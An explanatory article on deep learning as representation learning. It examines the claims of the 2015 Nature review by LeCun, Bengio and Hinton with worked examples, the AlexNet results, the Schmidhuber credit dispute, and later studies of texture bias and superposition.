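# Deep learning as representation learning: the 2015 Nature review and the tests of its claims

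## What is representation learning, and how does a deep network do it?

Representation learning is a group of machine learning methods that automatically find useful features in raw data. A feature is a property such as an edge in a photograph or the topic of a sentence. A representation is a list of numbers, or vector, that stands for the input inside a system and whose parts respond to features. Deep learning is representation learning with neural networks of many layers, in which each layer turns the representation from the layer below into a new one. Today's language models and image recognisers work this way.

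In May 2015 Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, three long-standing advocates of neural networks, published the review "Deep learning" in Nature. They argued that one general-purpose procedure can learn the features that engineers used to design, and that such systems therefore improve with more data and computation.

### Features designed by hand

In the older practice, experts first wrote a feature extractor, a program that turned raw data into a short list of measurements they expected to matter, and a simple classifier then weighed the measurements. Only the weights used in this second step were learned from data. To decide whether a restaurant review is favourable, for instance, an engineer might count its words, the words that appear in a list of positive words, and the uses of "no". These hand-engineered features are 3, 1 and 0 for "dessert was great", an example from the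 standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024). A linear classifier multiplies each value by a weight, adds up the products, and gives one answer if the sum is above a threshold and the other if it is not.

In *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) attributed much of the labour of applying machine learning to designing features by hand. They acknowledged that these features supply human knowledge that the learning algorithm cannot extract for itself, but designing them was slow and made every new application laborious.

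A simpler approach is to skip the extractor and give the classifier the pixels. Even a 32 by 32 colour image contains 3,072 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. A linear classifier with one weight per number for each category in effect holds a single template per category and measures how well the image matches it. *CS231n Notes 1 2 Linear Classification* (2017), a copy of notes from a Stanford course on computer vision, gives the example of a horse template that looks like a horse with two heads, because the horses face left in some training photographs and right in others.

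The 2015 review gives the example of a classifier that must tell Samoyeds, a fluffy white dog breed, from white wolves. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses and places may have very little in common pixel by pixel, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose against the same background may match almost everywhere. The classifier has to group the first pair and separate the second, and a weighted sum of pixels is badly suited to both tasks. If the sum exceeds the threshold for "dog" on a picture of a dog facing left and on a picture of a dog facing right, it also exceeds the threshold on the average of the two pictures, which looks like a double exposure. The wolf's sum will also be close to the Samoyed's unless the classifier puts heavy weights on the few pixels where they differ, and those pixels change when the animal turns its head.

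The review's claim that such a classifier "could not possibly" manage it is a little too strong for any four particular photographs. With 3,072 weights to adjust, one can nearly always find a setting that sorts four images correctly, but that setting won't correctly sort the next thousand. The task needs a representation that is selective, meaning that it changes with the details that separate a dog from a wolf, and also invariant, meaning that it does not change with pose, lighting or background. The review called this the selectivity–invariance dilemma.

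Kernel methods, popular in the 1990s and 2000s, offered an alternative to designing features by hand. They compare a new input with stored training examples using a generic measure of similarity, and they assume that inputs close together should get similar answers. Bengio and his co-authors objected that this works only for inputs near the training examples, while the number of ups and downs in the function to be learned may grow exponentially with the number of interacting factors. No collection of examples covers every combination of pose, lighting, breed and background.

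### A network small enough to check by hand

A neural network consists of units. Each unit takes some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum z through a simple non-linear function. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A layer is a set of units that work in parallel on the same inputs. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. The weights and biases together are the network's parameters, though people often call all of them "weights".

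Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 that a single linear unit cannot detect when exactly one of two inputs is on. The answer should be 1 for (0,1) and (1,0), and 0 for (0,0) and (1,1). The unit answers 1 when w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b is above zero, and 0 otherwise. A correct answer for (0,0) requires b ≤ 0. Correct answers for (1,0) and (0,1) require w1 + b > 0 and w2 + b > 0. Adding those two inequalities gives w1 + w2 + 2b > 0, and hence w1 + w2 + b > −b ≥ 0. So the unit also answers 1 for (1,1), where the answer should be 0.

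Two hidden units are enough to compute XOR. In the solution Jurafsky and Martin describe, h1 = max(0, x1 + x2), h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), and the output is h1 − 2·h2.

| Input (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | Output h1 − 2·h2 | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The pair (h1, h2) is the network's new representation of the input. In the original coordinates, the four inputs are the corners of a square and the two classes are on opposite diagonals, so no straight line separates the classes. In the new coordinates, (0,1) and (1,0) both map to (1,0), while the other two inputs map to (0,0) and (2,1). The line h1 − 2·h2 = 0.5 now separates the classes, with (1,0) on one side and (0,0) and (2,1) on the other.

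This is a small version of the Samoyed problem. The inputs (0,1) and (1,0) differ in both numbers, and each is the farthest input from the other, yet they belong together. The input (1,1) differs from each of them in only one number but must be separated from both. The hidden layer merges (0,1) and (1,0) and moves (1,1) away from them.

It can do this only because of the ReLU. Without it, h1 would be x1 + x2, h2 would be x1 + x2 − 1, and the output would reduce to 2 − x1 − x2, or 2, 1, 1 and 0 for the four inputs. A stack of purely linear layers, whatever its size, always reduces to one linear layer.

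The hidden layer is also a small example of a distributed representation, which describes an input with many features that can be active in different combinations. The input (0,1) switches on one hidden unit and (1,1) switches on both. Bengio and his co-authors compared this with methods that assign each input to one of N clusters. Twenty clusters can distinguish only twenty kinds of input, while twenty features that are each on or off can distinguish up to 2²⁰, or about a million. Depth makes the representation even more efficient, because later layers can use the same feature in many ways. These counts measure what a network could express and don't show whether training will find the right features.

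### One step of training

In the example above, people chose the weights. A real network starts with small random weights and improves them through training. Training requires a training set, which is a collection of inputs with their right answers, and an objective function, which is a formula that measures how wrong the outputs are.

Suppose the only wrong number in the small network is the weight on h2, which is −1 instead of −2. For the input (1,1), the hidden units give h1 = 2 and h2 = 1, so the output is y = 1·2 − 1·1 = 1. The target is t = 0, so the error under the objective function E = 0.5·(y − t)² is 0.5.

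The gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the error would rise if that weight rose slightly. By the chain rule, this is the rate at which the error changes with the output, multiplied by the rate at which the output changes with the weight. Here the first rate is y − t = 1, and the second is h1 = 2 for the first output weight and h2 = 1 for the second, so the gradient for the two output weights is (2, 1). Gradient descent moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. With a step size of 0.1, they go from (1, −1) to (0.8, −1.1), and the output for (1,1) becomes 0.8·2 − 1.1·1 = 0.5, half its previous value.

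The network learns a representation by also passing the error back to the hidden units. The training set has targets only for the output, not for h1 and h2, but the chain rule still gives the rate at which the error changes with each. For h1 the rate is (y − t) times its old output weight of 1, which is 1, and for h2 it is −1. So the error would shrink if h1 were smaller and h2 larger. The sums inside both hidden units are positive, where the ReLU has slope 1, so the rates pass through unchanged. (If a sum were negative, the rate would become zero, because the ReLU is flat there.) Both inputs are 1, so the weights into h1 fall from 1 to 0.9 and its bias from 0 to −0.1, while the weights into h2 rise from 1 to 1.1 and its bias from −1 to −0.9. If all of these change together with the output weights, the hidden units give 1.7 and 1.3, and the output for (1,1) is −0.07, slightly past the target.

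Backpropagation is the procedure that works out these rates one layer at a time, from the output back towards the input. Several groups found it independently in the 1970s and 1980s. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) wrote in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* that its ability to create useful new features distinguished it from earlier, simpler methods, which could adjust only the weights on features already given.

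Updating the network on one example can make its answers worse on others. Before the full update, the network's output for (1,0) was 1, which is correct; afterwards it was 0.42. Only one number in the network was wrong, but the step changed all eight, because the gradient measures how much each weight influences the error, not which weight is wrong. Training therefore averages the gradients over a small batch of examples, takes a step, and repeats this with new batches for thousands or millions of steps. This method is called stochastic gradient descent because each batch gives only a rough, noisy estimate of the gradient for the whole training set. After training, the developers measure the error on a test set, which contains examples they kept out of training. A network that does well on the test set generalises, at least to new inputs of the same kind.

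### Networks for images, sequences and text

Backpropagation works on almost any arrangement of units whose outputs vary smoothly enough with their weights. The arrangement still matters because it builds in an inductive bias, an assumption that makes the learner prefer some solutions to others. Three arrangements recur in the history since 1986.

A convolutional network, or ConvNet, is built on the assumption that a pattern worth detecting in one part of an image is worth detecting in every part. Each unit takes its input from a small patch, and all the units that detect the same pattern share the same weights. For a 32-by-32 colour image, a detector for patches of 3 by 3 pixels has 27 weights and a bias, and it fits in 900 positions. If 900 units each had their own weight for every number in the image, the layer would need about 2.8 million weights. In one dimension, sliding the weights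 (−1, 1) along the signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 gives the responses 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, where the 1 marks the step up. If the step moves one place to the left, the responses become 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. A pooling layer then keeps only the largest response in each neighbourhood. The maximum over the first two positions is 1 in both cases, so the pooled representation is invariant to this shift. It would change if the step moved one place to the right of its original position, because the response would then fall in the next neighbourhood.

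A recurrent network handles sequences such as speech and text. It takes one element at a time and keeps a state vector, which it recomputes at each step from the previous state and the new element, always with the same weights. The final state therefore depends on the whole sequence. To train the network, one can treat the steps as the layers of a very deep network and apply backpropagation as usual. But backpropagation multiplies the error signal by some factor at every step back. Over a hundred steps, a factor of 0.9 shrinks the signal to less than a thirty-thousandth of its size, and a factor of 1.1 multiplies it nearly fourteen thousand times. Long short-term memory networks, a variant from 1997, ease the problem with memory cells that copy their contents forward until a learned gate clears them. Both versions must still finish one element before starting another, so the work is hard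 to spread over parallel hardware. *Attention and the Transformer Architecture* (Minneker, 2026) takes this practical limit as the starting point for what came next.

The transformer, which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced in 2017 for machine translation, lets every element of a sequence draw directly on the others. Its central operation, attention, updates the vector for a word by first scoring it against the vectors of the words before it and its own. Each score is a dot product, calculated by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Wollowski (2025), in *Transformers*, presents the score as a measure of similarity, though in a working model learned weights first transform the vectors, so training determines what counts as similar. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1; scores of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24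 and 0.09. The word's update is an average of information from the scored words, weighted by these shares, and an ordinary layer of units then processes the result. The network computes the shares, or attention weights, anew for each input, using learned weights that stay fixed after training. Some of the resulting links make grammatical sense. In an example from a newer draft of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook (2026), one part of a trained model connects "her" back to "she" in the phrase "as she got some expert opinions on the damage to her home".

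### Where the examples come from

Everything so far has assumed supervised learning, in which people label each training input with its right answer, which is expensive. Self-supervised learning creates the task from the data itself, most often by hiding the next piece of a text and having the model predict it. These pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the German word "Energieinhalt" (energy content) is split into three tokens. The model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and the objective function is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. If a model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 after "so long and thanks for", and "all" comes next, the error is 0.82. The error would be zero if the model had given "all" a probability of 1.

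Developers usually train a network on broad data first (pre-training), then train it further on a smaller set for a particular use (fine-tuning). Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters, on more than 15 trillion tokens, and Jurafsky and Martin put the biggest current models at many trillions of parameters. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data and the computation used to train it. Sample efficiency measures how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance.

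A network that scores well on a test set may still fail on inputs from elsewhere. Suppose every white wolf in a collection of photographs stands in snow and every Samoyed stands on grass. A network trained on them can reach a low error by detecting snow, and a test set drawn from the same collection will not reveal this. Snow is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not in the wider world. Using the network on photographs of Samoyeds in snow would involve a distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it is used on. Networks can also be tested with adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make the network get them wrong.

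## What did the 2015 review claim, and on what evidence?

"Deep learning" fills nine pages of Nature and cites 103 works. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton mostly explained methods and made their claims in scattered single sentences, often qualified with "typically" or "may". The result that best supported these claims came from a 2012 image recognition contest.

### The 2012 ImageNet result

ImageNet is a collection of more than 15 million photographs from the web in about 22,000 categories. Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues built it, and workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, labeled the images. An annual contest used a subset with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. The usual measure was the top-5 error, the share of test images for which the right label was not among a system's five best guesses.

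The winning entry in the 2012 ImageNet competition had a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012, reissued 2017) describes the winner, a ConvNet now called AlexNet. The team only cropped each image to a fixed size and subtracted the average value, so the network took in nearly raw pixels. It had five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, in which each unit takes input from every unit in the layer below. In total it had 60 million weights and 650,000 units. Training involved about 90 passes through the images and took five to six days on two graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many similar calculations in parallel. The runner-up averaged several classifiers that worked on statistical summaries of hand-engineered features.

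The 2015 review described this as almost halving the error. The reduction was 42%, and the winning figure came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first been trained on all 15 million images.

| System | Top-5 error, 2012 contest |
|---|---|
| Runner-up | 26.2% |
| One network | 18.2% |
| Average of five networks | 16.4% |
| Average of seven networks | 15.3% |

Even a single network did far better than previous methods. On the 2010 ImageNet contest data, the best top-5 error had fallen only from 28.2% to 25.7% since the contest, and AlexNet lowered it to 17.0%.

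Krizhevsky and colleagues ranked the unusual parts of their design by importance and put the ReLU first. In a test on smaller images, a four-layer network with ReLUs reached 25% training error six times faster than one with the older S-shaped function. They wrote that without that speed they could not have experimented with networks this large. They ranked spreading the network over two GPUs second. The two-GPU network's top-5 error was 1.2 percentage points lower than that of a network that had half as many detectors in each convolutional layer and ran on one GPU.

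They also had to limit overfitting, in which a network fits quirks of its training examples instead of patterns that hold for new ones. Naming one of 1,000 categories takes about 10 bits, so the 1.2 million labels supplied about 12 million bits for setting 60 million weights. The team added random crops and mirror images of the training images, which multiplied the number of examples by 2,048, though the new ones were very similar to each other. They also used dropout, which switches off each unit in certain layers with probability one half every time the network processes a training example, so that no unit can rely on particular others.

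The review attributed the success to GPUs, ReLUs, dropout and the altered copies of training images. It did not list the labelled data set, which Krizhevsky and colleagues called "the essential missing ingredient" in an epilogue to the 2017 reissue of their paper.

### Seven claims and their support in 2015

1. Layers of features "are learned from data using a general-purpose learning procedure". In images, the authors wrote, the first layer typically detects edges and the second typically detects arrangements of edges, while the third "may" combine these into parts of objects. The evidence weakened in the same order. One can display AlexNet's 96 first-layer detectors as small pictures, and they show stripes at various angles and coloured blobs. The evidence for the higher layers was indirect. When Krizhevsky and colleagues looked for the training images whose vectors in the last hidden layer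 were closest to that of a test image, they found dogs for a dog and elephants for an elephant, in a variety of poses and with quite different pixels. That is good evidence of a selective and invariant representation at the top, but it doesn't reveal what the middle layers detect. For text, the authors reported that networks trained to predict the next word gave similar vectors to "Tuesday" and "Wednesday", and to "Sweden" and "Norway". (See "Do trained networks learn the features that the review described?")

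2. Deep learning "requires very little engineering by hand", and so can easily take advantage of more computation and data. GPUs had made training 10 or 20 times faster, and Krizhevsky and colleagues reported that their results improved as they made the network larger and trained it longer. But the review contains no measurement of how fast errors fall as data or computation grows. The claim is also truer of features than of networks. The AlexNet team chose the number of layers, the size of each detector and the constants in a normalisation formula, and they reduced the step size by hand three times during training. They argued, too, that even ImageNet was too small to specify the task, so that the model needed a lot of prior knowledge, which convolution supplied. (See "Why does adding data, weights and computation keep helping?")

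3. The method is "applicable to many domains of science, business and government". The support was strongest in images and speech. A deep network set a record on a small-vocabulary speech benchmark in 2009, and by 2012 its descendants were running in Android phones. The authors also listed wins over other machine learning methods in predicting the activity of drug molecules, analysing particle accelerator data, reconstructing brain circuits and predicting the effects of mutations in non-coding DNA. They cited only one or two works for each. For particle physics these were a conference paper and the web page of a 2014 competition. For language they claimed no more than "extremely promising results". They did not list any problems on which deep learning had lost to other methods, so a reader could not tell how wide "many" was. (See "Does one learning procedure work for every kind of data?")

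4. Poor local minima are "rarely a problem with large networks". A local minimum is a setting of the weights that no small change can improve, and in the 1990s many researchers expected gradient descent to get stuck in bad ones. The authors answered that training nearly always reaches solutions of similar quality, wherever it starts, and that most places where the gradient is zero are saddle points. The function x² − y² has a saddle point at (0, 0), which is the lowest point along x and the highest along y, so a step along y still reduces the value. A local minimum has to curve upwards in every direction. If a coin toss decided the curvature in each of 20 directions, only about one flat point in a million would qualify. (Real networks are not coin tosses, but they have millions of directions.) The authors cited two papers from 2014, one co-authored by LeCun and one by Bengio, and wrote that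 the analysis "seems to show" that almost all the saddle points with few ways down have similar errors. AlexNet offered some practical support, since it started from small random weights and in every run one GPU's detectors came to specialise in colour while the other's mostly ignored it. All of this concerns the error in training, and a network can reach a low training error and still generalise badly. (See "Why does adding data, weights and computation keep helping?")

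5. "Many natural signals are compositional hierarchies", and depth exploits this. Edges form motifs, motifs form parts and parts form objects, much as sounds build up into syllables, words and sentences. Removing any one of AlexNet's middle layers made its first guess wrong on about 2% more of the images, although no convolutional layer held more than 1% of the weights. The authors also cited a comparison with monkeys that looked at the same pictures as a ConvNet. The network's high-level units accounted for half the variance in the activity of sets of 160 neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the brain's visual pathway. Both findings fit the claim, but neither shows that the layers in between detect parts. (See "Do trained networks learn the features that the review described?")

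6. Distributed representations and depth each give an exponential advantage, provided the data have "an appropriate componential structure". The advantage of distributed representations is that a network can handle combinations of features that never occurred together in training. Older language models counted short sequences of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words there are 10²⁵ possible sequences of five, and almost none of them will appear in any collection of text. A network with similar vectors for "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" can apply what it learned from a sentence about one to a sentence about the other. For depth the authors claimed only "the potential" for a gain, which a small example can illustrate. The function g(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − 0.5) needs two ReLUs and has one peak between 0 and 1. Feeding its output into a second copy gives two peaks, and a third copy gives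 four. Ten copies in a row use 20 hidden units and produce 1,024 straight pieces. A network with one hidden layer would need at least 1,023 units to match that, because each ReLU adds at most one bend. The saving depends on the regular, repeated folds, and an arbitrary zigzag with as many pieces would not allow it. The evidence here was mostly mathematics of this sort, not experiments on trained networks. (See "Can learned representations handle new combinations and reasoning?")

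7. The authors ended with forecasts. They expected unsupervised learning, which uses data without labels, to become "far more important in the longer term". Their argument was that people and animals learn mostly by observation, and they admitted that supervised learning had recently done better. They expected language systems to improve greatly by learning to attend to one part of a text at a time, as some new translation and captioning systems did. In vision they expected much of the progress to come from ConvNets combined with recurrent networks that learn from rewards where to look. Early versions already classified images better than systems that do not choose where to look. (See "Which of the review's forecasts about methods came true?") Finally, they wrote that major progress in AI would come from combining representation learning with complex reasoning. The demonstrations were tiny: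 one network with a separate memory read a 15-sentence version of *The Lord of the Rings* and correctly answered "where is Frodo now?", and another learned to sort a list. (See "Can learned representations handle new combinations and reasoning?")

### Origins and omissions

Little of the argument was new in 2015. Bengio, Courville and Vincent had made much of it in *Representation Learning*, a survey published in a journal in 2013, and LeCun, Bengio and Hinton cited it for the condition about componential structure. The theory of distributed representations came largely from Bengio's earlier papers.

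The review describes a revival of neural networks around 2006, after most machine learning researchers had given up on them by the late 1990s. A group brought together by the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, including all three of the review's authors, found a way to start training without labels. They trained one layer at a time to reconstruct the activity of the layer below, then added an output layer and fine-tuned the whole network with backpropagation. This worked especially well when labels were scarce. The review concludes that only small data sets need the layer-by-layer stage.

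Perhaps for that reason, the review never treats the need for data as a limit. Its authors described a typical system as having hundreds of millions of weights and "hundreds of millions of labelled examples". AlexNet had 1.2 million, roughly a hundredth of that. They did note that the successes of ConvNets in the 2000s came in tasks with relatively abundant labels, but they didn't ask what would happen in fields where labels are rare or expensive, or why a child needs so few. (See "How much more data do networks need than people, and can the gap be closed?")

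They wrote even less about failure. The review covers training difficulties, such as overfitting and error signals that vanish over many steps, but almost nothing about the mistakes of successfully trained networks, even though it mentions that Mobileye and Nvidia were putting ConvNets into vision systems for cars. The benchmark scores it relied on could not have revealed that a network was using a shortcut that worked in both the training and test data. The review cites a 2014 paper by Christian Szegedy and colleagues on deeper ConvNets but not the 2013 paper in which Szegedy and others reported adversarial examples (see "Why do networks with high test scores fail when their inputs change?").

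### Reception and the dispute over credit

In 2025 Nature ranked the review 16th among papers published since 2000, based on citations in five databases, according to the University of Toronto's *Four papers authored by U of T scholars*. The AlexNet paper came 8th and the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer came 7th. Researchers often cite a review as an introduction to its subject, so the ranking is better evidence of the review's reach than of its accuracy.

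The best-known objection was about credit. Jürgen Schmidhuber (2015), in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, listed nine points on which he thought LeCun, Bengio and Hinton had passed over earlier work, some of it his own. (The "conspiracy" was, he wrote, their own name for themselves.) Schmidhuber is a co-inventor of the long short-term memory network. His main complaints were these:

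- Alexey Ivakhnenko published a working method for training deep networks in 1965 and described one with eight layers in 1971. It added layers one by one, fitted them by regression and pruned the units that did not help.
- Control theorists derived the continuous form of backpropagation in the early 1960s, and Seppo Linnainmaa published the modern, efficient form in 1970.
- Schmidhuber had pre-trained deep recurrent networks without labels in the early 1990s, long before the 2006 revival.
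- ConvNets on GPUs were winning contests before AlexNet. In 2011 his group's system won a traffic sign contest and, by his account, did twice as well as people.

Several of these complaints are accurate. The review cites neither Ivakhnenko nor Linnainmaa, and it dates the discovery of backpropagation to "the 1970s and 1980s". But it does cite a traffic sign paper from Schmidhuber's group, and it calls long short-term memory networks a crucial ingredient in recent advances.

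Most of the critique concerns who did the work first and does not dispute the seven claims. In 2010 Schmidhuber's group set a record for recognising handwritten digits with a plain deep network on GPUs, and he took this to suggest that better use of hardware had mattered more than better algorithms. This point supports the claims, since it is close to the review's own argument about computation.

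An anonymous post on the Chinese programming site CSDN, *深度学习大神也撕逼?*, reproduces what it presents as LeCun's reply on Google+. In this copy, LeCun accepts that many people had used the chain rule before and that a few had thought of training machines with it, but argues that nobody made it work for multilayer learning until the mid-1980s. He compares this to aviation, where others had left the ground earlier but the Wright brothers get most of the credit because they built the first fully controllable aeroplane. He also defends the statement that mainstream researchers had largely forsaken ConvNets before 2012 by saying that reviewers had rejected countless papers of his on them. Krizhevsky and colleagues describe one such rejection in their 2017 prologue. The leading computer vision conference turned down a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks and so, in the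 reviewers' view, gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

LeCun's answer is reasonable for backpropagation, since even Schmidhuber says it was first applied to neural networks in 1982. But the answer doesn't apply to Ivakhnenko's deep networks, which worked without backpropagation.

Hinton conceded more when Schmidhuber criticised a prize citation in 2020. According to Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020), he wrote that he had never claimed to have invented the method, and that David Rumelhart had reinvented it long after people in other fields. He also wrote that he and his co-authors had failed to cite earlier inventors in their first publications because they did not know the history. He did claim to have clearly demonstrated that backpropagation could learn interesting internal representations. He had already corrected part of the record in the 2017 prologue to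 the AlexNet paper, which cites Linnainmaa.

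## Do trained networks learn the features that the review described?

The review described networks that detect edges first, then parts, then whole objects. Experiments since 2013 strongly support the start of this sequence. The evidence is much weaker for the last step, in which a network fits parts together into a whole shape, at least for the ConvNets of the review's time.

### Looking inside the layers

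The weights of a first-layer detector can be displayed as a picture, but a fourth-layer detector's weights apply to the outputs of other detectors and mean little to a person. To show what such detectors respond to, Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, ran a slightly altered AlexNet in reverse. They put an image through the network, kept the response of one detector, set the others in its layer to zero, and passed that response back down to the pixels. Pooling discards positions, so they recorded where each maximum had come from. The result was a picture of the patterns that had activated the detector. They made nine such pictures for each detector, from the nine images that activated it most.

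Detectors in the second layer responded to corners and other combinations of edges and colours. In the third layer they responded to textures, such as mesh, and to printed text. The fourth layer had detectors for dogs' faces and birds' legs, and the fifth for whole objects, such as keyboards, in a variety of poses. Apart from the textures, this is close to the review's sequence. A person can easily misname a feature. The nine images for one fifth-layer detector seemed to have nothing in common until the reconstructions revealed that it was responding to the grass in the background.

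Zeiler and Fergus also tested for parts by masking the same spot, such as the left eye, in five photographs of dogs. They recorded which numbers in the representation went up and which went down. In the fifth layer, masking an eye or the nose affected the representation more consistently across dogs (disagreement scores of 0.067 to 0.079) than masking random patches did (0.107). In the seventh layer, the scores were almost equal. Five dogs are a very small sample, but the result suggests that the fifth layer contains something like a feature for eyes.

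Yosinski, Clune, Bengio and Lipson (2014) tested how general these features are in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* They split ImageNet's 1,000 categories at random into two halves and trained an eight-layer ConvNet on each. They then copied the lowest layers of one network, froze them, added new layers on top, and trained only the new layers on the other half of the categories. With one or two copied layers, the new network did as well as a network trained on those categories from the start. With three it did slightly worse, and with four to seven its accuracy fell further.

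Specialised features explain only part of this loss. As a control, Yosinski and colleagues froze the lower layers and retrained the upper ones on the same categories, so specialisation could not lower accuracy. Accuracy still fell when they froze the lowest three to six layers, and it fell most with four or five frozen. Features in neighbouring middle layers had adapted to each other during the original training, and retraining only the upper layers did not recover the combinations that had formed. With six or seven layers frozen, this effect faded and specialisation caused most of the loss. When the team let the copied layers keep learning, accuracy was on average 1.6% higher than in networks trained only on the target categories.

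These results fit a sequence from general features to specific ones. They also mean that some features in the middle layers cannot be transferred to another network on their own, because they work only alongside the features they developed with.

### Texture or shape

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, quoted the review as one statement of what they called the shape hypothesis, that ConvNets recognise objects by building up complex shapes. To test it, they used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. They made 1,280 images in which shape and texture belonged to different categories, such as a cat with elephant skin. People and four networks trained on ImageNet sorted the images into 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of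 the time, and ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer ConvNet, chose it 22.1% of the time.

ImageNet seems to be a large part of the reason that networks rely on texture. A version of ResNet-50 whose features each cover at most 9 by 9 pixels can't represent the outline of a cat, yet its top five predictions included the right label for 70% of ImageNet images. The ordinary version reached 92.9%. Texture is therefore enough to do fairly well, and it may act as a shortcut (see "Why do networks with high test scores fail when their inputs change?"). Geirhos and colleagues then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. The restricted network scored only 10% on these images. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on them learned to use shape, and its share of shape answers on the conflict test rose to 81%. So the general-purpose procedure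 can learn shapes if the training data require it.

Some newer models reach high scores without repainted images. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports 87% for a transformer trained on about four billion images. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) began training with blurred, low-contrast, weakly coloured images and gradually made them clearer, following measurements of human eyesight from birth to age 25. Their most shape-driven ResNet-50 reached 90%, against 34% for the same network trained on sharp images throughout. The contrast schedule had the largest effect, giving 73% on its own, while the blur schedule alone gave 41%. A milder version kept the usual accuracy and reached 70%.

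| Who or what classified the images | Shape answers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | Geirhos and colleagues |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | Geirhos and colleagues |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | Geirhos and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | Geirhos and colleagues |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | Geirhos and colleagues |
| ResNet-50, repainted images | 81% | Geirhos and colleagues |
| 22-billion-parameter transformer | 87% | *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* |
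| ResNet-50, developmental schedule | 90% | Lu and colleagues |

*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) tested models that take both images and text, and found no clear link between how often they answered by shape and the size of their language model. OpenAI's GPT-4V, from 2023, had one of the lowest shape scores.

It is less clear what the test measures. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, pointed out that the score is a ratio, so a model that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%. When they let ImageNet ConvNets answer with any of the 1,000 categories, the networks named the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%. People also had trouble, often disagreeing about which texture an image contained. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic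 Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) identifies another flaw: the texture also fills the background. Removing it there raised the shape scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted images had.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, removed one kind of information at a time instead of putting shape and texture in conflict. They smoothed away texture, or cut each image into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3-by-3 grid destroys the overall shape but leaves many parts intact, while a 6-by-6 grid breaks up the parts as well. A conventionally trained ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture and 83% with the 3-by-3 shuffle, but only 28% with the 6-by-6 shuffle. On the 6-by-6 shuffle, people kept 76%, and newer training methods raised the network's figure to 62%. Most of the images were ones that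 a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, which may inflate such networks' scores, but the contrast between the two grids is hard to explain if texture is all that matters.

This result suggests that the older networks relied on something like the parts the review described, but usually did not need those parts to be correctly arranged. Lu and colleagues found further support for this in a second test, which used pictures in which the elements of a scene together form a large, simple shape. An ordinary ResNet-50 named the shape in 8.7% of cases and one trained on repainted images in 14.3%, although repainting had nearly quadrupled the score on the conflict test. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 15.2% and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 21.2%. Training on the developmental schedule produced a score of 36.2%, the highest of any model they tested. A high share of shape answers on the conflict test can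 therefore come from local contours, with little sensitivity to the overall shape.

### Why one unit rarely equals one feature

Zeiler and Fergus assigned one pattern to each detector, but many units respond to several unrelated things, especially in language models. One explanation is that a network needs more features than it has units, so it stores them as overlapping directions in the representation. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic demonstrated this in small networks in 2022 and called it superposition.

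Two units can store three features if the features are vectors at 120 degrees to each other, such as A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). The reading for each feature is the dot product of its vector with the representation, with negative results replaced by zero. If only A is present, the readings are 1 for A and 0 for B and C, whose dot products are −0.5. Any one feature on its own is read without error in this way. However, the first unit takes part in all three features, so nobody could tell from its responses which one it stands for. If A and B are present together, the vectors add up to (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The network then has the right features but at half strength, which is why superposition works well only when few features are present at once.

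In 1,000 dimensions, two random vectors of length 1 typically have a dot product of about 0.03, so a network can store many more than 1,000 features with little interference. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) expressed this idea as a statistical model in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*. In their model, a representation is a sum of a few attribute vectors, each multiplied by a strength, plus noise. An object has the same attributes in every network, but the vectors and strengths differ between networks.

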